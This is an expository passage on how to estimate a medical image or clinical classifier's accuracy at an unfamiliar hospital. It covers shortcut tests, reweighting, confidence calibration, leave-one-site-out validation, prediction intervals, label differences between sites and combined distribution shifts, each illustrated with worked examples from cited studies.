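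A second difficulty is that the ordinary classifier may not use the same cue as the shuffled model. The shuffled model can use only the histogram, while a model trained on intact images can use better cues. Suppose a classifier detects metal hip implants on CT scans perfectly, and the hospital scans most patients with implants on one machine. A shuffled model might reach an AUROC of 0.90 by using that machine's typical brightness. The formula would then predict an external AUROC of 0.60 for a classifier that would work almost anywhere. A tester can check for this error by changing the brightness of intact images and seeing whether the ordinary classifier's scores change.

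Even when the classifier uses the cue, AUROCs do not add up the way the formula implies. For example, a brightness cue and a real sign of disease might be independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in healthy and diseased patients. If the cue alone has an AUROC of 0.63 and the best combination of the two has 0.85, that combination would score about 0.82 at a hospital where the cue was unrelated to disease, whereas the formula gives 0.72. Real networks may rely on a cue more heavily than the best combination does. But if this calculation is roughly right, brightness explains only about a quarter of the Boston classifier's loss at Stanford, and the formula came so close partly because other differences between the hospitals happened to account for the rest.

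The opposite error occurs with shortcuts that have a shape or a position. Shuffling scatters the pixels of a text marker or a chest tube across the image. Ong Ly and colleagues expect that a visible object such as a ruler will still change the histogram enough for the shuffled model to detect it. But a small letter in the corner covers a tiny fraction of the 102,400 pixels in one of their X-rays, and shuffling erases its position, which may reveal the hospital. A classifier could depend on such a marker while the shuffled AUROC stayed near 0.5, and the estimate would then be too high. Ong Ly and colleagues suspect that undetected shortcuts explain the slight overestimate for discharge summaries.

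They point out that the same formula works with other ways of hiding the disease. For a pneumonia classifier, the tester could cover the lungs and leave the rest of the X-ray visible, including markers and the edges of the picture. Unlike shuffling, this requires the tester to know where the disease can appear.

The method also depends on an honest attempt to train the shuffled model. A developer who trains it badly will get an AUROC near 0.5 and can report that the data contain no shortcuts. The method tests only for shortcuts, so it does not measure losses in accuracy from a different case mix or different rules for assigning the diagnosis.

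### Reweighting patients to match published figures

Hospitals often publish averages for their patients, such as the percentage who are over 65 or have diabetes, even when they cannot share individual records. In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) use such figures to make the original test patients resemble those at the new hospital.

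Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 90% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If 30% of patients at the training hospital are older, its overall accuracy is 87%. To imitate a hospital where 60% are older, the tester gives each older patient a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.57 (0.4/0.7). The weighted accuracy is 84%.

With many published averages, countless sets of weights would fit. Let z_i hold the features of patient i that appear in the published figures, and μ the new hospital's averages. The method picks the weights w_i that satisfy

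Σ w_i z_i = μ, with Σ w_i = 1 and every w_i ≥ 0,

and that are as close to equal as possible. The solution has the form w_i ∝ exp(ν·z_i), where the vector ν contains one number for each published average. The tester then computes the AUROC or another measure on the weighted patients. If the new hospital has published separate averages for patients with and without the disease, the method can match those too.

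The training hospital must have at least some patients of every kind found at the new one. El-Hay and Yanover split a group of British patients with ulcerative colitis by age and estimated how well a model trained on the older patients would do for those aged 34 or under. They had to leave age out of the features, since no weighting of people over 34 can produce an average age of 25. The software can detect a mismatch like this because no solution exists, but it cannot detect differences that don't appear in the published averages.

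In simulations with 5,000 patients, the AUROC was about 0.84 internally and about 0.73 externally. The estimate of external AUROC was off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between features were similar at both sites, and by 0.043 when they differed strongly. Published tables seldom report these correlations.

El-Hay and Yanover also used British primary care records to estimate how well existing stroke risk scores would rank women with an irregular heartbeat in other databases. For one score, called ATRIA, the estimate's 95% confidence interval included the published AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval excluded the published AUROC, but the estimate was still a better guide to it than the British AUROC. These scores use a short list of features such as age and diabetes. Making such estimates for an image classifier is harder, because no hospital publishes averages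 that fully describe its X-rays.

Reweighting on patients' features alone fails when patients with the same features have a different probability of disease at the new hospital. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) reports a possible example. The researchers developed a model at four hospitals and tested it at a fifth, using only the patients there who resembled those in the training data. A gap between internal and external performance remained. They suggest that similar patients had different outcomes at the fifth hospital, which matching on features cannot correct.

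A tester can instead allow for a limited difference of this kind. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, address a hospital that must choose between its existing survival model and a new one before it knows what happened to its own patients. If a patient's true chance of survival is m, and the old and new models predict q₀ and q₁, the difference in their expected squared errors is

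(q₁² − q₀²) − 2(q₁ − q₀)m,

and a negative value favours the new model. The tester estimates m at the original hospital and lets its log-odds differ at the new one by up to γ in either direction.

For example, if the old model predicts 60% survival and the new one predicts 70% for a group in which 75% survived at the original hospital, the difference is 0.13 − 0.15 = −0.02. With γ = 0.2, survival at the new hospital could be anywhere from 71% to 79%. The difference would then range from −0.012 to −0.027, so the new model is better across the whole range. The old model could be better only if γ exceeded 0.48, which would allow survival to fall below 65%.

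When the range includes zero after allowing for sampling error, the procedure recommends neither model. In simulations with γ = 0.2, it recommended the better model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the amount of data, and the worse one in at most 0.1%. In three tests on cancer patients, it never recommended a model that later outcomes showed to be worse. The hospital still has to choose γ, because the predictions for its own patients contain no information about γ.

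### Using the classifier's own confidence

If the new hospital can supply images without diagnoses, the tester can estimate accuracy there by running the classifier on them and averaging its confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely diagnosis. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the average confidence equals the accuracy. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the tester first corrects the confidence using labelled images from the training hospital.

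One correction sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those images. Suppose the classifier classifies 85% of its labelled images correctly, and 85% of them have a confidence above 0.72. If 74% of the new hospital's images are above 0.72, the estimated accuracy there is 74%.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They trained it on one public collection and estimated its accuracy on seven others from different institutions. Estimates based on average confidence were off by an average of 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the threshold method and 3.9 for their own tool, MOVAL. MOVAL averages three different estimates. It also makes a separate correction for each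 diagnosis, because networks tend to be overconfident in common diagnoses and underconfident in rare ones.

An error of 3.9 points would be small enough to be useful, but the error varied a lot between the seven collections (standard deviation 3.8). Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, so a hospital with a new task may not get estimates as accurate as theirs.

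MOVAL estimates sensitivity and positive predictive value, the measures doctors care about most, much less accurately than it estimates accuracy. Its error, averaged over the skin lesions and two sets of everyday pictures, was 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. One of the everyday sets has 100 categories, which makes these averages worse than they would be for a typical diagnostic task. Still, a clinic that wants to know how many melanomas a classifier will miss can't assume that the error for sensitivity is as small as the error for accuracy.

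All of these estimates assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same chance of being correct at both hospitals. Li and colleagues designed their estimate for acquisition shift and state that it requires the hospitals to have similar patients and the same rules for assigning diagnoses. A change in those rules can make any number of answers wrong without changing the images or the classifier's confidence, so the estimate stays the same.

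A classifier can also be confidently wrong at a new site. Young and colleagues found this with their melanoma model, even after they had corrected its confidence. When the shift is severe, Li and colleagues recommend checking the estimate against a small sample of labelled images from the new site. They also treat strong disagreement between confidence measures as a warning that the shift is more than a change of scanner.

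### Agreement between models

A tester with several classifiers can run them all on the new hospital's unlabelled images and count how often they disagree. If two classifiers give different answers for 20% of the images, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate must be at least 10%. The error rate could be far higher, since both may be wrong when they agree. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the tester has to assume that the classifiers mostly make different mistakes.

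*Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a related idea to rank six large chest X-ray models for a new hospital. The method trains auxiliary classifiers on opposite assumptions about the unknown diagnoses and combines their discrepancies into one score for each model. In tests on three moves between hospitals, the best rank correlation with the models' real performance was 0.943. With six models, this means the ranking was correct except that two adjacent models were swapped. A random ranking would do at least this well about once in 120 attempts.

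Such a ranking can help a hospital choose a model, but it does not show whether the best one is accurate enough to use. Agreement is most misleading when all the models share a shortcut. If two COVID-19 classifiers have learned to recognise the hospital that supplied the positive images, they will agree almost perfectly at a third hospital, whatever diseases its patients have. The test therefore works better with models trained on data from different hospitals than with copies that differ only in their random seeds.

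## Holding out real hospitals

A developer who has confirmed diagnoses from several hospitals can train a classifier on some of them and test it on another to measure its accuracy at an unfamiliar site. The scanners, patients and routines all change together, as they do when a new hospital installs a classifier, and the developer doesn't have to decide how much blur to add or how strong to make a shortcut. The results are still easy to misread, because developers rarely have data from more than a few hospitals, and those hospitals may share shortcuts.

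### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Leave-one-site-out testing gives each hospital a turn as the unfamiliar one. With five hospitals, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside every patient from hospital A.
2. Train the classifier on the other four hospitals.
3. Run the trained classifier on hospital A's patients and record the results.
4. Repeat the process for each of the other hospitals, starting from an untrained classifier each time.
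5. Report the five results separately as well as their average.

Step 2 includes everything that learns from data, such as choosing features, rescaling measurements and picking a threshold. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a guide to designing such tests, shows that letting test patients influence these choices can inflate accuracy. Its example has 60 patients with random diagnoses and 10,000 features of pure noise. When a tester picks the best features using all 60 patients and then cross-validates the classifier, its accuracy appears to be 93.3%. When the tester picks them using only the training patients, accuracy is 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve. If the developer needs to compare settings, one of the four training hospitals can serve as a validation site.

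The tester should also calculate the AUROC separately for each hospital, because pooling the scores from all five would let differences in prevalence between hospitals affect the result, as they did in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues.

Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation divides all the patients at random into ten groups and tests on each group in turn, after training on the other nine. Every group contains patients from all five hospitals, so the result estimates accuracy on new patients at those hospitals, not at an unfamiliar one. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) describes two opposing errors in such estimates. They tend to be slightly too low because each model trains on only part of the data, but too high as estimates of accuracy at a new hospital because the training data include patients from every hospital in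 the test.

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the difference with three invented centres, each with 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. The centres' devices shift some of the measurements.

| Test | Accuracy | Diseased patients missed, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centres mixed in ten folds | 93% | 8 | 6 |
| Centre 1 held out | 89% | 12 | 10 |
| Centre 2 held out | 80% | 22 | 18 |
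| Centre 3 held out | 61% | 43 | 35 |

Accuracy in the ten mixed folds ranged only from 91.7% to 95.0%, which could easily give a tester false confidence. Repeating the mixed test with new random folds would make the estimate look even more precise, but it still wouldn't measure accuracy at a new hospital. The three held-out centres averaged 76.7%, which is a poor guide to accuracy at any one of them. These numbers were made up for teaching, so they can't be used to estimate how large the difference between mixed and held-out accuracy usually is.

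Leave-one-site-out testing evaluates the training procedure. With five hospitals, it tests five models, and the developer then usually trains a sixth on all the data and releases that one. The released model has learned from one more hospital than any of the tested models, which may help it, but nobody has tested it at an unfamiliar hospital. Because of underspecification, it may behave differently there from the models that were tested. A held-out site also reveals little if it hardly differs from the others, as with the southern US region that was no harder for intensive care models than the regions they came from.

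### Summarising results across sites

Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, propose four summary measures for models that classify ECGs and brain-wave recordings. They use a related design in which each classifier learns from a single source, and they test it on that source and on all the others. Let S(a→b) be the score of a classifier trained on source a and tested on source b, and let K be the number of sources. The measures are

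mean within-source score = (1/K) Σ S(a→a)

mean cross-source score = [1/(K(K − 1))] Σ S(a→b), over all pairs with a ≠ b

worst pair = the lowest S(a→b) with a ≠ b

gap = mean within-source score − mean cross-source score.

They calculated these for several training methods, using ECGs from three groups of sites. The table gives AUROCs for three of the methods, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Within source | Across sources | Worst pair | Gap |
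|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the diagnosis | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.854 | 0.004 |
| MERL, pretrained on ECGs and their written reports | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.018 |
| Pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the signal | 0.720 | 0.706 | 0.638 | 0.014 |

The gap can be misleading by itself. It was smaller for the model that learned to fill in hidden signal than for MERL, although MERL was far more accurate everywhere. A classifier that guessed at random would have no gap. The worst pair scored 0.04 to 0.07 below the mean cross-source score, a difference that the mean alone would hide. But the worst score also tends to fall as a tester adds sites. Three sites give six pairs and ten sites give 90, and the lowest of 90 noisy results will usually be lower than the lowest of six. Comparing models by their worst pairs is therefore fair only if they were tested on the same sites.

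These scores can also differ from leave-one-site-out results because a classifier trained on four hospitals together can learn that one has more disease than another and use the hospital's identity as a shortcut. A classifier trained at a single hospital cannot learn this shortcut, so cross-source scores may miss this weakness in a product trained on pooled data.

### What five hospitals reveal about a sixth

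Suppose a developer has tested at five hospitals and found a mean AUROC of 0.82. The standard deviation between hospitals is 0.05, and the standard error of the mean is 0.025. (These figures are invented.) The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

0.82 ± 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.77 to 0.87.

This interval describes the average over many similar hospitals. A hospital considering the product wants to know its own AUROC, which could be well above or below the average. A prediction interval allows for this:

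m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here m is the mean, τ is the standard deviation between hospitals, and SE is the standard error of the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of hospitals. With five hospitals, t is 3.18 instead of 1.96, because five results give only a rough idea of how much hospitals vary. The interval is

0.82 ± 3.18 × √(0.05² + 0.025²), or about 0.64 to 1.00.

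The developer's data are thus compatible with the classifier being nearly perfect at the next hospital or too weak to use there. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow the interval, which would still run from about 0.65 to 0.99 even with unlimited patients at each. Testing at 50 hospitals that varied just as much would narrow it to about 0.72 to 0.92, and most of the remaining width would come from real differences between hospitals.

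The same limit applies to individual predictions. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, studied models that predict a quantity, such as length of stay, instead of a diagnosis. They divide the expected squared error at a new centre into three parts: error in estimating the model, variation between centres, and variation between patients that the model cannot explain. More training data reduce only the estimation error. In one simulation, the variance between centres was 4 and the unexplained variance was 1, so the error could not fall below 5 on average. Drawing the 200 training patients from 40 centres instead of five reduced the error from 5.90 to 5.21.

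With very few sites, the prediction interval is too wide to be useful. For the three invented centres of Baygin and colleagues, the formula gives 77% plus or minus about 210 percentage points. They recommend reporting the observed range instead with only three centres.

The formula also assumes that the tested hospitals and the next one are random draws from the same population. This assumption can fail badly. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) trained models in Oxford to detect COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests, then tested them on later patients in Oxford, at three other UK hospital groups and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Their neural network's AUROC was similar at the four UK sites, with a mean of roughly 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.017. From those figures, the formula gives a range of about 0.71 to 0.87 for the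 AUROC at a new hospital. The actual values were 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi.

Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases and were treating the most severe COVID-19 cases. Between 65% and 75% of the patients in their data had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% in the UK. Four similar UK results were therefore a poor guide to performance at the Vietnamese hospitals. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports the same pattern for ten image classifiers, which lost little accuracy at an unfamiliar UK hospital trust but did poorly on data from abroad.

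Sensitivity also varied within the UK, despite the stable AUROC. Yang and colleagues had chosen a threshold intended to give 85% sensitivity, but the network's sensitivity at the UK sites ranged from 69% to 84%. In Ho Chi Minh City, sensitivity was 91%, but specificity was only 14%.

### When the diagnosis is tied to the site

Leave-one-site-out testing requires hospitals that each have both diseased and healthy patients. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) examined a public dataset in which not every hospital had both. The dataset contains measurements from a pressure-sensitive walkway that researchers could use to recognise Parkinson's disease from the way people walk.

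| Site | People with Parkinson's | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

Sifat and colleagues first cross-validated on all 133 people together, with nobody in both the training and test groups. A model using 159 gait measurements had an AUROC of 0.882. A model using only each person's site did better, at 0.955. Adding the gait measurements to site, age and sex did not improve the result.

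Everyone in the JHOC group had Parkinson's and nobody in the Bayview group did, so an AUROC could be calculated only when Seattle was the held-out site. A model trained on the other two sites had an AUROC of 0.576 in Seattle (95% interval 0.375 to 0.770), compared with 0.668 (0.477 to 0.836) for cross-validation within Seattle.

These intervals include both chance and useful accuracy, so the study leaves open whether gait measurements help detect Parkinson's, and the 0.882 cannot be taken as evidence that they do. The model trained on JHOC and Bayview was also at an unusual disadvantage, because every difference between those two sites looked like a sign of disease during training. The Bayview group, for example, was 13 years older on average than the JHOC group.

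All three sites used the same equipment models, software and protocol, but the gait measurements could still predict a person's site among people with the same diagnosis. Standardising equipment therefore does not guarantee that site and diagnosis can be separated. A simple precaution is to tabulate diagnoses by site before training, as in the table above, and to check how well site alone predicts the diagnosis.

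### Shortcuts that also work at the held-out hospital

A classifier can pass at a held-out hospital for the wrong reasons. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on a type of dataset common early in the pandemic, in which the X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites and those without it came from the NIH. When they tested the networks on Spanish X-rays, performance fell by about half.

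The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data, where both groups of images came from the same region, and these also did badly on the other dataset. Simpler networks did badly too, as did the original networks when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so differences in labelling are unlikely to explain the poor results.

The networks relied partly on the markers that show left and right. The researchers swapped these markers between the X-rays of one patient with COVID-19 and one without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

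More troublingly, some of the performance that survived on the external data may also have come from shortcuts. The networks used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Other networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could gain accuracy in each by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They did not measure how much of the surviving half came from shortcuts, so that conclusion is partly an inference. Their external data came from separate collections of positive and negative images, which made a shared shortcut more likely than it would be at a single ordinary hospital.

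A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can look for it without another hospital. Mussabayeva and colleagues fit two simple classifiers to the output of the same pretrained network. The "exposed" classifier learns from data in which the recording device is associated with the diagnosis. The control learns from the same data, reweighted so that device and diagnosis are unrelated. The tester then weights the test records in two ways, once to reproduce the original association and once to reverse it, and calculates

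G = (exposed AUROC, original − exposed AUROC, reversed) − (control AUROC, original − control AUROC, reversed).

The patients and recordings are the same throughout, so a large G means that the exposed classifier relies on the association. One test used brain-wave recordings with a deliberate shortcut, the choice of reference electrode (the point against which the other electrodes' voltages are measured). G was about 0.20 to 0.22. Removing information about the reference electrode brought G close to zero but changed the ordinary and cross-reference AUROCs by less than 0.002, so the problem had not been visible in those scores.

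The result is harder to interpret when the association arose naturally. In 8,888 ECGs from two devices at one site, 82% of the recordings from one device were normal, compared with 29% from the other. G was 0.023 for one pretrained model and 0.060 for another. But a classifier that used only age, sex and the year of recording had a G of 0.061, so much of the apparent reliance on the device may reflect the kinds of patients recorded on it.

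### Different patients or a worse model?

When accuracy falls at a held-out hospital, the tester needs to know whether its patients are harder to assess or the model has learned something that does not hold there. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* tries to separate these explanations using records from the Netherlands Heart Registration. The models forecast whether a patient will die within 30 days of receiving a new aortic valve through a catheter, but the method would work equally well for diagnosis.

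The researchers used 10,693 patients from five hospitals and held out each hospital in turn. They trained a logistic regression model on 80% of the patients from the other four and kept 20% for an internal test. To measure how unusual a new patient was, they used the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the four development hospitals rebuilds records less accurately for unfamiliar kinds of patients, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient.

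They then made two comparisons. In the first, they matched the held-out patients to the development patients by giving each one the weight

w(x) = (similarity to the development patients) / (similarity to the held-out hospital's patients).

If the model does as well on the weighted patients as on the internal test, case mix explains the drop in performance. If a gap remains, the model may have overfitted, or patients with the same features may have different outcomes at the new hospital.

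The second comparison leaves the weights alone and splits the held-out patients into similar and dissimilar groups. A patient counts as dissimilar if the distance exceeds that of 90% of the development patients. The researchers calculated a Brier score for each group, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. The overall Brier score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. Suppose the internal score is 0.030 and the score at the new hospital is 0.036. If 80% of the new patients are similar and score 0.030, and the other 20% score 0.060, the dissimilar patients account for the entire increase.

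Scores were worse at four of the five held-out hospitals than on the internal test. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four, which suggests that differences in patients caused most of it there, but it remained at Hospital 5. At all five hospitals, the model did markedly worse on dissimilar patients. At Hospital 4, its error increased gradually with distance and then jumped for the most unusual tenth of patients. A hospital with this pattern could use the model for most patients and have the software withhold predictions for very unusual ones.

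The researchers suggest that similar patients had different outcomes at Hospital 5, but this is uncertain. The hospital's death rate was 2.7% (2.8% after matching), compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. It had only about 45 deaths among its 1,672 patients, so chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

The Brier score also complicates the comparison between similar and dissimilar patients. Even a perfect risk estimate p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.029 for a patient with a 3% risk and 0.090 for one with a 10% risk. If dissimilar patients are at higher risk, their scores will be worse however good the model is. The AUROCs also differed between the groups, so higher risk probably doesn't fully explain the difference in Brier scores.

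Another way to separate the two causes is to train a model at the new hospital and test it there. Yang and colleagues did this in Vietnam. Using the same measurements, local models had AUROCs of 0.664 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.662 in Hanoi, better than the UK model had there but far below the 0.79 it achieved in the UK. COVID-19 therefore seems to have been harder to recognise from these measurements at the Vietnamese hospitals, perhaps because many of the patients without it had other serious infections. When the researchers continued training the UK model on patients from Ho Chi Minh City, its AUROC there reached 0.707, so the local model had not reached the best performance possible.

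### When hospitals disagree about the diagnosis

A classifier can also appear to fail because doctors at the held-out hospital diagnose the disease differently. In *Signal-based differentiation of essential and dystonic tremor*, Selzam, Häring and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish two disorders that make the hands shake but need different treatment. They used motion-sensor recordings of 37 patients with essential tremor and 27 with dystonic tremor, from specialist centres in Graz, London and Seville.

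The best combinations of signal features were 90.2% accurate in Graz, 78.3% in Seville and 71.7% in London. When the researchers pooled the three centres, the best accuracy was 69.0%, not far above the 58% they would have got by diagnosing everyone with essential tremor. They left out one patient at a time in this analysis, so the training data included patients from every centre. Accuracy could be lower at a centre left out entirely.

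Selzam and colleagues conclude that even expert centres diagnose the two disorders inconsistently. They had processed all the recordings in the same way, and standard measures of tremor differed between centres even among patients with the same diagnosis. But each centre had used its own equipment and settings, so the recordings could still have differed for technical reasons. The figures for single centres are also probably too high, because the researchers searched more than 6,000 features for the ones that best separated a few dozen patients. Baygin and colleagues' example with random features shows how well such a search can appear to work even when the features are unrelated to the diagnosis.

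*Phenotypical Differentiation of Tremor Using Time Series Feature Extraction and Machine Learning* gives their explanation some support. It applied similar methods to essential tremor and the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and reports that signal features reliably distinguished the two across centres, although the patients differed notably between centres. Differences between centres therefore do not always prevent a classifier from transferring. To find out whether diagnosis is the problem, a tester could ask the same specialists to assess a sample of patients from every centre, without knowing the local diagnosis, and score the classifier against their answers.

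### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Regulators ask developers to consider differences between sites but leave much of the test design to them. In their 2021 principles for machine learning in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator call for training and test data that are independent of each other. They list the patient, the way the data were acquired and the site as possible sources of dependence. If both sets include patients from the same hospitals, the dependence on site remains.

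The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data for high-risk systems to reflect the geographical and functional setting where they will be used, as far as their purpose requires. This is a reason to test a diagnostic classifier at hospitals like those that will buy it. Results from four UK hospitals would be weak evidence that it would work at a specialist infectious disease hospital in another country.

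TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting checklist for studies of prediction models, calls for researchers to report the number and location of the centres, and whether and how they assessed differences in performance between hospitals or countries. None of the three documents sets a minimum number of hospitals or a maximum acceptable loss of accuracy.

Baygin and colleagues want multicentre studies to publish the counts of correct and incorrect results for each centre, not just an average with an interval, and to describe how each centre acquired its data. Sifat and colleagues add a comparison with a model that predicts from the site alone. With these figures, a hospital could find the tested site most like itself and see how many diseased patients the classifier missed there.

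## Why differences between hospitals are hard to simulate

Few developers can hold out data from more than a handful of real hospitals, so simulating others would be useful. But nobody knows how much blur to add to match a given hospital's images, and an image generator needs examples from the new scanner. Even a tester who could reproduce the new hospital's images exactly would not know the classifier's accuracy there, because accuracy also depends on which of those patients have the disease.

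### The same images fit many values of accuracy

Suppose a developer has labelled images from hospital A and unlabelled images from hospital B. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, its accuracy at hospital B is

accuracy at B = Σ P_B(x) · P_B(Y = f(x) | x), summed over all possible images x.

The unlabelled images show how common each kind of image is at hospital B, which is P_B(x). The labelled images show how often each kind of image goes with disease at hospital A. Neither set shows P_B(Y|x), the probability of disease given an image at hospital B. Unless the developer assumes something about that probability, the classifier's accuracy at hospital B could be anything from 0% to 100%, given the data. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable because even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

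For example, a classifier flags 150 patients at hospital A, of whom 100 have clear signs of disease and 50 are borderline. Hospital A counts all 150 as diseased, so every flag is correct. Hospital B has patients with identical images but confirms the diagnosis with a stricter test, which rejects 40 of the borderline cases. The classifier flags the same 150 images there, but only 110 of the flags (73%) are correct.

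| Borderline cases that hospital B rejects | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100% |
| 20 | 130 | 87% |
| 40 | 110 | 73% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% |

The images and the classifier's scores are the same in all four rows, so a method that reweights hospital A's patients or averages the classifier's confidence gives the same estimate for each row. That estimate can be correct for only one of them.

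Knowledge from outside the images can narrow the range. If doctors at hospital B say they would dispute only borderline cases, the share of alarms they would confirm must lie between 67% and 100%. A few local diagnoses help more. If a specialist there checks 50 randomly chosen alarms and confirms 37, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 84%.

A tester could simulate a stricter diagnostic test by relabelling some borderline patients as healthy. But the result would depend entirely on how many labels the tester changed, which is what the tester needed to find out.

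### Hospitals label the same disease differently

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) examined the labels in four large public collections, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and Spain. Software extracted most of these labels from radiologists' reports. Boston and Stanford used the same rule-based program, and the NIH used another. The Spanish collection used neural networks, and people reviewed 27% of its reports by hand.

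The collections also label uncertain findings differently. If a radiologist writes that fluid around the lungs cannot be excluded, the finding is labelled uncertain in the Stanford collection, but such findings are often labelled simply yes or no in the NIH collection. The names of the diagnoses differ too, so to compare the collections, Rafferty and Rajan followed a radiologist's advice and counted "lung lesion" in two of them, and "mass" or "nodule" in the other two, as lung cancer. Many nodules are harmless, so the share of these cases that are actually cancer could vary between collections.

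Two radiologists checked the labels on 120 images from Boston and 120 from Stanford, with 20 images per site for each of six labels. One agreed with 52% of the Boston labels and the other with 59%. For Stanford, they agreed with 49% and 50%. The labeling software was often wrong. At least one radiologist rejected the labels on 70 Stanford images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. In one Boston case, the report described no signs of pneumonia, but the software recorded pneumonia.

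These rates do not apply to the full collections, because the sample gave rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. The radiologists also disagreed with each other about a fifth of the images. A labelling error creates a shift only if it is more common at one site than at another. This may be true of enlarged hearts, where the radiologists accepted 80% and 95% of the Boston labels but only 50% and 65% of the Stanford ones, though 20 images per collection are too few to be sure.

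Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on the others. One design had an AUROC of 0.879 in Boston and 0.501 at Stanford, which is no better than chance. Differences in labelling are unlikely to explain a drop this large, since Ong Ly and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 when they moved a classifier between the same two collections. Depending on the design, networks trained on Stanford images had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.88 on the Spanish ones. Each design was trained with only one random seed, so details of training may have mattered as much as the data.

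Pathology laboratories also differ in how they label cases. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 36 Dutch laboratories that graded ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. The share of cases graded as high ranged from 30% to 73%. Some of this range may reflect different patients. But if the patients were alike, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the grades of the laboratory at 30% would give a different grade from the laboratory at 73% in at least 43 of every 100 cases.

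A tester who knows the new hospital's labelling rules can use them to relabel the original test patients, then rescore the classifier's predictions against the new labels. Relabelling chest X-rays this way requires the written reports, which the NIH has not released.

### Single changes do not add up

Most stress tests change one thing at a time, whereas a new hospital usually differs in many ways at once. Adding up the losses from separate tests gives the right total only if the changes do not interact:

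interaction = loss from both changes together − loss from the first alone − loss from the second alone

Two made-up classifiers show how far off the sum can be. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Classifier | First change alone | Second change alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can use either of two cues, and each change removes one | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Relies on scanner contrast; the first change reverses that link and the second adds blur | 40 | 10 | 40 | −10 |

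The first classifier would pass both tests that remove a single cue, then fail at a hospital where both cues were missing. For the second classifier, adding the harm measured in the two separate tests overstates the combined harm, because blur cannot do much more harm once the shortcut has caused an error.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied such combinations on a large scale. They used picture collections that record several attributes of each image, such as an object's shape, colour and size. The model had to recognise one attribute, and the researchers used the others to create three kinds of shift:

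- A spurious correlation, in which another attribute, such as colour, matched the correct answer in all but 1% of the training images.
- Low data drift, in which some values of an attribute were rare in training.
- Unseen data shift, in which some values were missing from training altogether.

Every combination of attributes was equally common in the test images. The researchers applied the shifts alone, in pairs and all together, each to a different attribute. With three more datasets that contained natural shifts, the experiments included 168 pairs of training and test data. The researchers compared 26 methods and evaluated more than 100,000 models.

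Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose, but the spurious correlation alone lowered it more than the other two shifts combined. Adding either of those two to the spurious correlation hardly lowered accuracy further. The second made-up classifier showed the same pattern.

Methods that helped against one kind of shift tended to help against the others. Pretraining on everyday photographs raised a standard network's average accuracy on the constructed shifts from 62% to 82%. Without pretraining, two well-known robustness methods reached only 60% and 63%.

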